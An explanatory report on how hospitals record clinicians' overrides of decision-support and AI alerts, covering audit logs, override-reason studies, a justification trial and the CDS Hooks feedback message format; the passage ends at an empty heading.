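# Recording clinicians' disagreement with AI, and putting AI recommendations in the medical record

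## Where a clinician's disagreement with AI advice can be recorded

Hospitals and clinics use software that advises doctors and nurses about individual patients. The advice may be a warning that two drugs interact, a mark on an X-ray, or an estimate of the chance of a dangerous infection. Clinicians can decide against the advice, and often do. Their disagreement may be recorded in the patient's notes, in a computer log or in a report to the people who maintain the software, or it may not be recorded at all. These records can help a hospital find software that gives bad advice, but a patient's lawyer can also use them against the clinician who disagreed.

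Such software is generally called clinical decision support, a broad term. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, lists alerts, guidelines, ready-made sets of orders, documentation templates and diagnostic aids among the software's forms. Disagreement arises over advice about a particular patient, because general reference material gives no patient-specific recommendation to override.

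Developers produce that advice in two ways. The older way is to write a rule, and one of the FDA's examples is software that flags a low potassium level when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. People can read a rule, so a doctor who thinks a warning is wrong can often point to the faulty condition. Kusterbeck (2023), in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?*, quotes the informatics professor Dean Sittig on interaction warnings that don't account for how the patient takes the drug, so that a skin cream can set off a warning meant for drugs that people swallow.

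The newer way is to train a model on past data. ONC, the US government's health-technology office, describes predictive tools in its leaflet for clinicians, *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), as those built on "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data", and gives the risks of sepsis and readmission as examples. Because nobody wrote those relationships down, a physician who disagrees with a score of 0.74 can say that the patient looks well, but can seldom say which step of the calculation went wrong. The developer may also replace the model next month, which is why *Agentic systems in computational pathology* recommends storing a stable model version with every output. Without it, a reviewer cannot tell which model the physician was disagreeing with.

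AI also differs from older hospital equipment because it supplies an interpretation, whereas a laboratory analyser supplies data for the clinician to interpret (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Rejecting that interpretation is closer to disagreeing with a colleague than to doubting a thermometer. Medicine has much more settled habits for recording a colleague's opinion than for recording a program's.

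### One night and four places

An invented case shows where disagreement is recorded. A man of 68 is on a surgical ward the night after a hip operation. Every fifteen minutes a trained model reads his vital signs and laboratory results and estimates his risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. At 02:14 the score rises to 0.74, above the hospital's threshold of 0.60. The night physician is at his bedside and doesn't know about the score. He is in pain because a dose of painkiller is late, which would explain his fast pulse, and he had a steroid during the operation, which can raise the white cell count without any infection. At 02:31 the physician opens his chart, and an alert proposes blood cultures and antibiotics. She dismisses it, picks "not clinically appropriate" from a list, orders the painkiller and asks the nurse to check him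 again at four. This is usually called overriding the alert, and the phrase she picked is her override reason.

**The patient record** is the collection of notes, reports, results and orders about one patient, which hospitals now usually keep in an electronic health record. Clinicians write it, each under their own name. US federal regulation *42 CFR 482.24* requires hospitals to keep a record for every inpatient and outpatient, identify the author of entries, and hold the record for at least five years. The MDU, a British doctors' defence organisation, gives the usual period for adults in England as eight years in its *Updated guidance on medical records management*. The record's readers are the clinicians who treat the patient next, the hospital's billing staff, the patient if they ask, and lawyers if there is a dispute. Under US privacy law, patients can generally also obtain information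 about the use of a predictive tool in a decision about their care, according to ONC.

A clinician can write a good note without recording that she disagreed with a sepsis alert. Her note might read "pulse 112, pain severe, painkiller late, no fever, wound clean, repeat observations at 04:00". Adding "sepsis alert noted, fast pulse attributed to pain" would record the disagreement. Whether to add it is usually up to her, and some clinicians would rather not have an AI's contrary opinion on file beside their own. Some hospitals build the recording of disagreement into their systems. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital in Shenzhen where physicians must give a reason when they change an AI-generated diagnosis. The AI system logs every override, but the diagnosis in the patient's record is always the version the physician approved.

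**The audit log** is the automatic trace of who did what in the record system. No person writes it. It covers who used the system, when, from where and for what, and ordinary users never see it, as *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains. Hospitals have historically used it to investigate security breaches, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, so its regular readers are privacy and security staff, though lawyers sometimes obtain it too. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* prints some real rows, each with a worker, a patient, an action and a time. In a system that also logs its alerts, the night on the surgical ward would look something like this:

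| User | Patient | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 4471 | Sepsis score calculated: 0.74 | 02:14:00 |
| System | 4471 | Sepsis alert displayed to Dr A | 02:31:08 |
| Dr A | 4471 | Alert dismissed: "not clinically appropriate" | 02:31:19 |
| Dr A | 4471 | Painkiller ordered | 02:33:40 |
| Dr A | 4471 | Progress note signed | 02:41:12 |

These rows show the eleven seconds between the alert and its dismissal, but not the twenty minutes at the bedside where she did her thinking. According to *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, such logs are known to miss work done outside the record system and must be combined with other methods to explain context and motive.

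How long logs are kept depends on the institution. Stanford University's *HIPAA Security* policy requires the hospital to keep log files at least until someone has reviewed them, while Texas A&M University advises keeping logs of activity in medical records for six years. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, appears to set no fixed period for these logs, according to *EHR Audit Logging Explained* by the compliance vendor Accountable. The files are also large, and *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* warns researchers that a site may delete them after a limited time. A log can therefore be deleted years before the clinical note from the same night.

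**Feedback data** are structured reports of how users responded to a recommendation, meant for the hospital's reviewers or the software's maker. ONC explains that, under rules that took effect in January 2025, certified record systems must let clinicians comment on a piece of advice and must be able to export the feedback. Each entry holds at least the intervention, the action taken, the user's feedback, the user, the date and the location. The entry for that night would show the sepsis alert, that it was overridden, the comment "pain, recent steroid" if Dr A typed one, her name, the date and the ward.

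This is the only one of the four places that exists to collect opinions about the software, but clinicians don't have to give any feedback. ONC describes the function for rule-based tools, so a trained sepsis model falls outside it unless the hospital or the maker has chosen to build an equivalent. The minimum list includes neither the patient nor the outcome, so a reviewer who wants to know whether Dr A was right must first identify the patient. Inside a hospital, the people who read the feedback tend to be the information systems team and the committees that approve alerts, both of which appear in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. The leaflet gives no retention period, so how long the feedback is kept depends on local policy and the contract with the maker. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a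 final rule from October, removes some certification criteria and revises others.

**An incident report** is an account that staff file when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Filing is usually voluntary, and the first report often comes from the people directly involved, according to PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer from the US agency for healthcare quality. Physicians file a very small fraction of reports, according to ECRI's *Event Reporting*. The hospital's safety and risk managers read the reports and may pass them to an outside patient safety organisation, where US federal law protects them. Retention periods vary, and the English records code, as Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust reproduces it, allows records connected with serious incidents to be kept for up to twenty years.

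At 02:31 there is nothing to report, so no incident report is filed. If the man is in intensive care with sepsis by nine, somebody will probably file one then, with the benefit of hindsight and perhaps without knowing that an alert fired. The physician herself should file one immediately only if she notices that the score used another patient's blood results. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (Oke, 2026), a design for hospital AI systems, treats a score attached to the wrong patient as a technical failure that needs an incident process, but treats a clinician who sees the intended result and reasonably chooses another course as exercising judgement.

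Even together, the four records don't show whether she read the score or closed the alert out of habit, as she does with a dozen others every night. They also don't show what she would have done without the alert. The values the model used at 02:14 may be impossible to recover unless someone arranged to save them, because the chart has since changed. Some disagreement also leaves no override to record. If the score had stayed at a reassuring 0.20 but she had suspected sepsis and started antibiotics anyway, she would have disagreed with the software just as strongly, with no alert to dismiss.

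### Telling one response from another

"Dismissed" is a crude word for what clinicians do with advice. A log that is to be of use in finding bad advice has to keep at least six responses apart, and on the surgical ward they would look like this:

| Response | What the physician does | What the log probably shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Orders cultures and antibiotics | Orders soon after the alert |
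| Changed | Orders cultures, holds back antibiotics | One of the two orders |
| Rejected | Decides that it is not sepsis | A dismissal, perhaps with a reason |
| Unsure | Wants another set of observations first | A postponement, or a dismissal if the screen has no such button |
| Ignored | Sees the alert and carries on | An alert with no response |
| Never seen | Has walked away from the open chart | An alert with no response |

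An alert that a clinician ignored looks the same in the log as one that nobody saw. Ignored alerts may be a sign that staff have stopped trusting the software, while unseen alerts are a delivery problem unrelated to the quality of the advice. A physician may also leave an alert unanswered because she agrees with it and has already done what it recommends, such as sending blood cultures. A reviewer who counts every unanswered alert as a rejection will blame the model for alerts that nobody read, and one who counts them all as agreement will miss any loss of trust.

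Existing menus don't always separate disagreement from uncertainty or delay. ONC suggests viewed, accepted, declined, ignored, overrode and modified as possible entries, but includes none for unsure. In the blood-pressure alert that *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes, the override reasons include "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" and "will review chart", which postpone a decision rather than reject the advice. Researchers sometimes merge the categories further. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* examined whether an alert prompted a meaningful clinical action, so it coded acknowledgement, deferral and dismissal all as 0. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the disagreements can't be identified from those codes.

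Acceptance can also be hard to interpret. If she orders cultures and antibiotics within a minute of the alert, she may have been about to order them anyway, or she may have ordered them because the alert recommended them. The second possibility is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The FDA divides the resulting errors into commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. It adds that the bias grows in urgent situations, because there is too little time to consider anything else. Sepsis at night is a clear example, and the FDA treats software that raises a sepsis alarm as a medical device partly for this reason.

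*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes confirmation bias as well as automation bias. Clinicians with confirmation bias favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their first impression and dismiss it when it does not. A fast "accept" or "reject" can therefore come from a clinician who checked nothing, and the log entry will look the same as one made after careful thought. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating an override with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. An override also does not prove that the software erred.

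### Three questions for any such record

The first question about any arrangement for recording disagreement is whether it captures which of the six responses the clinician gave, the reason for it, which output it concerned, and which version of the software produced that output.

A record of disagreement can also help safety review, meaning the organised examination of cases and trends to find harm or malfunction and correct the cause. An override rate helps only a little because, as Oke observes, it cannot by itself identify error. Recorded reasons help more. If forty physicians on surgical wards dismiss the sepsis alert and thirty of them mention steroids, reviewers can investigate whether the model is mistaking the effect of a common drug for infection. The thirty could be wrong, so the reviewers also need to know what happened to the patients.

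A record of the disagreement can help a clinician who is sued for negligence. Courts judge negligence by the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, US law still holds physicians to that standard when an AI has advised them, so following or rejecting the advice does not by itself decide the case. In Kusterbeck's article, Sittig advises that the record should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and made a decision. If that decision turns out to be wrong, the record then points to an error of judgement, which is easier to defend than carelessness.

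That is a reason for Dr A to write the extra line. But if the man dies, "sepsis alert noted, fast pulse attributed to pain" is the best evidence both that she thought about sepsis and that she set aside a warning. She has most reason to leave out the comment that reviewers would most like to have, perhaps "not sure about this one, the score has been odd all week".

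## Medication alerts and the reasons clinicians give for overriding them

Drug-safety alerts are the oldest large source of recorded disagreement between clinicians and software. They appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe with another drug, an allergy or poor kidney function, and researchers have been counting how often doctors dismiss them since about 2000. Nearly all of these alerts come from written rules rather than trained models, and most of the well-known studies date from before 2020. The studies are historical background for AI, but they are still the largest body of evidence on what clinicians write when they have to explain a disagreement.

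### How an alert fires and collects a reason

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it and the patient's record against a set of conditions. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, for patients taking digoxin. The rule triggered an alert if the patient's potassium was below 3.0 or if the record held no potassium result from the past 90 days. The alert advised the doctor to consider potassium supplements and repeat the blood test. The doctor could follow this advice or override the alert.

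Some systems let doctors override an alert without giving a reason. Others prompt the doctor to pick a reason from a list, type one as free text, or do both, according to Boxwala, Correa and colleagues in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (2024). There is no common list of reasons. Six organisations gave the team 150 override reasons from their own systems, and the team hoped that a shared vocabulary might eventually go into technical standards such as CDS Hooks, which connects decision support to record systems.

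### Why override rates run from 46% to 96%

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Some of the studies also sent reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, back to the charts to compare the overrides with criteria drawn from guidelines. Both figures depend heavily on the subject of the alert:

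| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky in old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Override rates vary almost as much within each row as between rows, so an alert's subject can't fully explain them. The workplace matters too. In one study in the review, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, an analysis of 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department, found smaller differences by seniority and by how ill the patient was. Residents overrode 64% of their alerts and senior faculty 56%. The override rate rose from 57% for the most severely ill patients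 to 69% for the least ill.

Residents overrode 64% of their alerts, and senior faculty overrode 56%. The override rate rose from 57% for the most severely ill patients to 69% for the least ill.

Clinicians override narrowly targeted alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines an alert that fires only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, which is an understandable reason to ignore the warning.

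In one intensive-care study in the review by Poly and colleagues, reviewers judged none of the drug-interaction overrides appropriate, while in another they judged 82% appropriate. The studies probably looked at different alerts and set different criteria. Doctors in intensive care surely don't differ that much, and careless judging is not an obvious explanation because reviewers within a study agreed closely with each other (kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). A hospital that uses a published figure is therefore also adopting the criteria behind it.

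Poly and colleagues suggest that any effort to cut alerts start with those for allergies and duplicate drugs, because reviewers so often agreed with doctors' decisions to override them. But five of the 23 studies looked at injuries from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase.

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts can also stop reading the useful ones properly, which is usually called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, describes overriding as a habit clinicians learn from false alarms, so that they eventually miss a true one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, explains the habit as a shift from deliberate to quick, shallow judgement. It cites a survey-based study in British hospitals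 in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied on the nurses' own reports at a single point in time, so it can't establish that the alerts caused these differences.

### What clinicians put in the box

If clinicians override alerts out of habit, they also fill in the reason out of habit. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians had a menu of eleven reasons. They gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that the alert was overridden. They typed text in 13,461 cases, roughly one in 300, and 68% of those entries were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", presumably entered just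 to close the window.

Override reasons that look sensible can be nearly as uninformative. The most common reasons in the review by Poly and colleagues were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the listed reasons are promises of future action, that some are irrelevant to the alert, and that other users often can't see which one the doctor chose. A nurse who could have done the monitoring may therefore not know that it was promised.

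In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode the blood-pressure alert 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they picked a reason that only postponed the decision. A reviewer would have to search each patient's later record to find out whether the clinician came back to it. The 98 free-text comments were more informative. Some clinicians disagreed with the recommendation, some said the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, and others thought the decision belonged to another physician.

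### Finding broken alerts in angry comments

The study by Aaron and colleagues began by accident, when a student at Partners HealthCare who was reading override comments for another purpose noticed that some of them were furious. The hospital group had collected the comments for audit, and nobody was assigned to read them as complaints about the software. The team decided to test whether it could use the comments systematically to find broken alert rules.

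The study covered every alert of one common type that users saw between May 2015 and March 2017, excluding those for test patients. During that time 282 rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received ten or more comments, 36,369 in all. For each of the 120 rules, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments, 4,868 altogether, and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if it had fired even once contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if it had worked as written but failed to account for an important fact in the chart. A second reviewer checked her conclusions, and the two settled any disagreements by discussion.

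Aaron and colleagues found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with no fault. That makes 75 faulty rules, or 62.5% of those they examined and 26.6% of all the rules in use. They call the figure unacceptable for safety. It is also a minimum, because they didn't investigate the 162 rules with few or no comments. But one misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, so the figure doesn't measure how often patients encountered a fault.

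The digoxin rule was among the broken ones. Doctors had written comments such as "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The laboratory sometimes stored a word instead of a number in the potassium field, such as "hemolyzed" when the blood cells in the sample had burst, and the rule then fired even if the patient had no low result. After the maintenance team fixed this problem, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database filed carvedilol under a slightly different class. Comments on that rule included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". A third rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine without checking whether they were taking it as eye drops.

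Few hospitals can investigate 120 rules by hand, so the team also compared three automatic ways of ranking the rules from most to least suspicious. They counted the faulty rules in each ranking's top 20, where a random order would put about 12. They also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one and would be 0.5 for a random order.

| Way of ranking the rules | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
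|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with "cranky" words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 17 | 0.738 |

Counting comments did slightly worse than chance, and the useful information was in what the clinicians wrote. A simple statistical classifier, trained on ten hand-labelled comments per rule, did hardly better than a list of irritable words, so Partners dropped it. Instead, the maintenance team began to receive a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours and the cranky ones highlighted. The comments averaged 25 characters, which made them short enough for people to read.

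The method would partly work for a trained model. A comment that the potassium is really 4.3 exposes bad input data, which a sepsis model can receive as easily as a rule can. But Aaron and colleagues could call a rule broken because it had violated its written logic. A trained model has no such logic, so a risk score of 0.74 for a patient who turns out to be well doesn't show that the model is broken, since even a good model will be wrong about some patients.

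### Language models as readers of comments

Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 override comments in a single year, too many for most teams to read closely. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to summarise the reasons in 3,919 of these comments from eight alerts. They first removed empty and single-character entries, "n/a", "ok" and comments that seemed to contain passwords. Two physicians also summarised the same comments, and five specialists then rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

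GPT-4 scored 3.4 for completeness and the physicians 2.7. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy, and the specialists found no invented content. The paper's abstract also reports an advantage for GPT-4 in usefulness, but the difference (4.0 versus 3.9) did not meet the study's threshold for significance. The larger limitation is that nobody checked whether the summaries helped anyone find a broken alert. Completeness was GPT-4's lowest score and matters most for safety review, because a summary of the common reasons can omit the one unusual comment that would have revealed a fault. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably miss less.

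Hospitals have since applied the same approach to AI tools. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* describes a 2025 Stanford pilot in which 26 clinicians used AI-written summaries of patient charts. They generated 783 summaries and commented on 124, and a language model sorted the comments by topic and tone. Clinicians may have left the other 659 without comment because they were satisfied or because they were busy. The system in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* collects a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, with listed reasons such as "hallucination" or "omission" and an optional comment, and the project team reviews reported incidents every month. Both systems collect feedback about the software, which clinicians can give without having overridden anything.

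Reading comments is only one way to find faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medications that fires when a physician starts the task before the pharmacist has finished. The rule runs as written but doesn't fit how staff work. Most of this research uses overrides to judge or suppress alerts, and *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that the research has not used them to train models.

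### Auditing overrides by patient race

A hospital can also use its override log to help check whether clinicians treat patients equally. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital published such an audit in 2021, covering 5,120,114 alerts. Clinicians overrode 82.27% of alerts for Black patients and 81.30% for White patients. Some individual alerts showed statistically significant differences, but these were generally small, and clinicians gave broadly similar reasons for both groups. The researchers concluded that any racist behaviour was probably not widespread across the hospital. They also found wide variation between individual clinicians, which they thought deserved a closer look.

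The log made an audit on this scale possible, but equal override rates are weak evidence that the two groups received equal care. The rates could match even if doctors overrode mostly bad alerts for one group and mostly good ones for the other, and only a review of the charts would reveal the difference.

A log of responses to alerts also leaves out cases where no alert fired. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, from July 2026, examined 2.85 million primary-care alerts in New York. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of them, and race made no significant difference to the response after the researchers adjusted for the clinician and the alert. The mix of alerts did differ by race. Relative to preventive-care alerts, medication alerts were less than half as likely to fire for Black patients as for White patients. The researchers can't tell from this whether Black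 patients needed fewer medication warnings or the rules failed to flag those who needed them, but an audit of overrides alone would have missed the difference.

### A trial that put the justification in the patient record

Most override reasons go into a log that colleagues never open. Meeker and colleagues tested what happens when others can see the reason, in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2016. The 18-month trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza, which antibiotics don't help.

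The researchers assigned each practice to none, some or all of three interventions. One suggested alternative treatments on the screen. Another, "accountable justification", asked the doctor to type a reason for prescribing the antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient record. If the doctor left the box empty, the record showed "No justification given", and a doctor who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything. The last intervention was a regular email that told clinicians how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers. Inappropriate prescribing fell everywhere:

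| Intervention | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% |

The rate fell by 18 percentage points under accountable justification, but it also fell by 11 points in practices with no intervention. The estimated benefit of accountable justification over the control practices was about 7 points, which was statistically significant. Peer comparison also had a significant benefit, but suggested alternatives did not. An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, had found no significant effect of any of the interventions on this kind of prescribing. The overall rate in the pilot dropped from 24.7% to 5.2%, which left little room for an intervention to lower it further. All the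 pilot's clinicians had taken an educational module beforehand, and they may also have prescribed more carefully because they knew that researchers were watching.

The improvement depended on continuing the interventions. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) summarises a follow-up in which inappropriate prescribing rose again after the interventions stopped.

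Requiring clinicians to justify their disagreements with AI in the same way might not help. The trial dealt with a decision that had a known right answer, so anything that discouraged doctors from prescribing was an improvement. With a sepsis alert, the right answer isn't known in advance. Suppose the physician on the surgical ward has to type a justification into the patient record before she can dismiss the score of 0.74, but can avoid typing it by ordering antibiotics. Some physicians in her place would order them, so the method that reduced unnecessary antibiotics in the trial could increase them on the ward.

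Requiring a reason only when clinicians disagree pushes them towards the software's advice, whether or not the advice is right. That could strengthen automation bias. It could also mislead reviewers, who would see fewer overrides and might conclude that the model had improved. A hospital could balance the pressure by also asking for a reason when clinicians accept advice, though they would have to type more. The trial doesn't show how strong any of these effects would be with AI. It also didn't separate the effect of having to write a reason from the effect of knowing that colleagues would read it, and it mainly measured prescribing, not whether the reasons helped anyone correct a faulty alert.

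Typing reasons is a serious burden. The New York study covered 512 clinicians over two separate years, and they took no action on about 2.4 million alerts. Had each of those required an explanation, the average clinician would have written around 4,750. Few people would write that many with care, and many would probably type entries like the Saudi ones instead. Hospitals can limit these requests to alerts that warn of severe harm, which gives clinicians fewer explanations to write and more reason to write them properly. According to the July 2026 review of alerts and nursing vigilance, only single-site studies have so far shown that this is feasible.

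## The CDS Hooks message that reports an override to the software's maker

Override reasons usually stay inside the hospital that collected them, so a company that runs advice software on its own servers can't see what clinicians did with the advice. *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard for clinical decision support (CDS), gives the hospital a way to report back. It comes from Health Level Seven (HL7), an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data. A hospital's record system uses the standard to ask outside software for advice about a patient and to show the answer to the clinician. The record system can then send the clinician's response to the software's maker, if both sides support this. A hospital can also run such software itself, and the responses then go to its own staff.

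### From an opened chart to a card

A hook is a point in a clinician's work, such as opening a chart or signing an order, at which the record system sends a request for advice. Suppose the sepsis model on the surgical ward runs on its maker's servers. When Dr A opens the patient's chart at 02:31, the record system sends those servers a request. It contains the name of the hook, a unique identifier for the request, and identifiers for Dr A, the patient and the hospital stay. The record system can attach the results the model needs, or include a short-lived access key that lets the maker's software fetch them. HL7 recommends that the servers respond within about half a second.

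The software returns a set of cards, or an empty list if it has no advice. Each card must have a one-sentence summary of under 140 characters, an urgency level and a source. It may also have its own identifier, a list of override reasons, and suggestions, which usually appear as buttons. The card for this patient might read "Sepsis risk 0.74: consider blood cultures and antibiotics", with one button for each order. The record system controls whether and how the card appears.

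Dr A dismisses the card. HL7 recommends that the record system then show her the maker's override reasons, and the system can add its own. She picks "not clinically appropriate" from the maker's list and types a short comment.

### The message, field by field

The record system can now send the maker this message, invented here but in the standard's format:

```json
{
  "feedback": [
    {
      "card": "7c1f0b52-3d8e-4a96-b1c4-5e2a90d7f613",
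      "outcome": "overridden",
      "overrideReason": {
        "reason": {
          "code": "not-appropriate",
          "system": "https://sepsis.example.com/override-reasons"
        },
        "userComment": "pain, recent steroid"
      },
      "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-11-12T07:31:19Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| card | Identifier of the card that the clinician answered | Yes |
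| outcome | "accepted" or "overridden" | Yes |
| acceptedSuggestions | Identifiers of the suggestions that the clinician accepted | Only for "accepted" |
| reason | Code for the override reason, with the address of the list it comes from | Only if the clinician picked one from the card's list |
| userComment | Free text | No |
| outcomeTimestamp | Time of the response | Yes |

The time in the message is in Coordinated Universal Time. If the hospital is five hours behind, a timestamp of 07:31:19 means Dr A dismissed the alert at 02:31:19 local time. Anyone comparing the message with the hospital's audit log has to make that conversion.

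The message doesn't name the patient or Dr A, and it doesn't give the score. The maker can recover all three by looking up the card's identifier, but only if it kept the original request and its own answer. Otherwise it knows only that someone dismissed a card at 07:31. Neither the card nor the message has a standard field for the model's version, so the maker has to log that as well.

Dr A's comment is now on the software maker's servers, and perhaps in the hospital's own logs, which gives a lawyer another place to look for it. The standard's feedback rules don't provide for copying the comment into the patient record, so the physician who takes over in the morning may never read it.

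### What the format leaves out

The format has two outcomes, and clinicians respond to advice in more ways than that. For the sepsis card, the maker would receive the following:

| What the physician does | What the maker receives |
|---|---|
| Orders cultures and antibiotics with the card's buttons | "Accepted", with both suggestions |
| Orders cultures with the card's button, holds back antibiotics | "Accepted", with one suggestion |
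| Decides that it is not sepsis and dismisses the card | "Overridden", perhaps with a reason |
| Wants another set of observations first | "Overridden" if she dismisses the card, otherwise nothing |
| Sees the card and carries on | Nothing |
| Never sees the card | Nothing |

The row for a partly accepted recommendation depends on how the maker designed the card. If one button covers both orders, a physician who wants only the cultures must either accept both and cancel the antibiotics, or dismiss the card and order the cultures herself. The maker would receive a full acceptance in the first case and an override in the second, although the clinical decision was the same.

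HL7 tells record systems to send nothing about an ignored card, partly because the clinician may still act on it later. This makes an override rate hard to calculate. If the maker sends 1,000 sepsis cards in a month and receives 60 acceptances and 140 overrides, overrides make up 70% of the responses but only 14% of the cards. Clinicians may have ignored some of the other 800 cards or followed their advice through the ordinary ordering screen, and the record system may never have displayed others. The maker may also receive several messages about the same card, which it has to avoid counting as separate decisions.

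Missing identifiers can distort the figures further. A card's identifier is optional, and without one the record system can't report on the card. A suggestion's identifier is also optional, and without one the record system doesn't report an acceptance. A maker that assigns identifiers to its cards but not its suggestions would therefore receive overrides and no acceptances, and might conclude that physicians always reject the software's advice. The maker can easily fix this because it assigns the identifiers.

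Under the standard, a record system may let clinicians dismiss a card without giving a reason, and it may omit the comment box. Omitting the box is a serious loss for safety review, because free-text comments exposed the faulty alert rules at Partners HealthCare. The software's maker also doesn't have to accept feedback. HL7 says only that it "MAY" do so, while record systems "SHOULD" be able to send it.

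Feedback about accepted suggestions can lack detail as well. *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request* (Strickland, 2021), posted on HL7's online forum, describes software that suggests a broad category of diagnosis, from which the clinician picks a specific one. The feedback identifies the suggestion but not the diagnosis the clinician chose. The current version of CDS Hooks, 2.0.1, still has no standard field for that diagnosis.

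CDS Hooks also lets software propose changes that the record system applies automatically, without showing the clinician a card. A clinician who later reverses such a change has disagreed with the software, but the feedback message can't report this because it has to identify a card.

HL7 reserves a place in the message for extensions, so a hospital and a maker can agree on extra fields, such as one to record "unsure" or the model's version. Other hospitals might not add the same fields, so the extra data wouldn't necessarily be comparable between hospitals. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026) gives November 24, 2026 as the planned publication date for version 3.0, but the working draft of the message in HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback* still has only the two outcomes.

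### Which record systems send it

It is unclear how many record systems send this feedback in practice. According to its *Change Log*, HL7 removed an early form of the function from version 1.0 until developers had more experience with it, then added it in version 2.0. At least one American maker of record systems, athenahealth, now documents the function. Its *athenaOne CDS Hooks Integration Guide* has sections on override reasons and on feedback about accepted and overridden suggestions. The guide lists only one hook, for selecting an order, so it offers no way to trigger the sepsis card when a doctor opens a chart. Documentation also doesn't show how many hospitals use the function.

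US certification may spread the use of CDS Hooks. The ASTP/ONC criterion *§170.315(j)(20) Workflow triggers for decision support interventions — clients* covers record systems that send requests to outside decision-support software. But reporting the clinician's answer is a separate function, which CDS Hooks only recommends that record systems support. US rules also require that clinicians be able to give feedback on rule-based advice, but they don't guarantee that the feedback reaches the software's maker through CDS Hooks.

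### A common list of reasons

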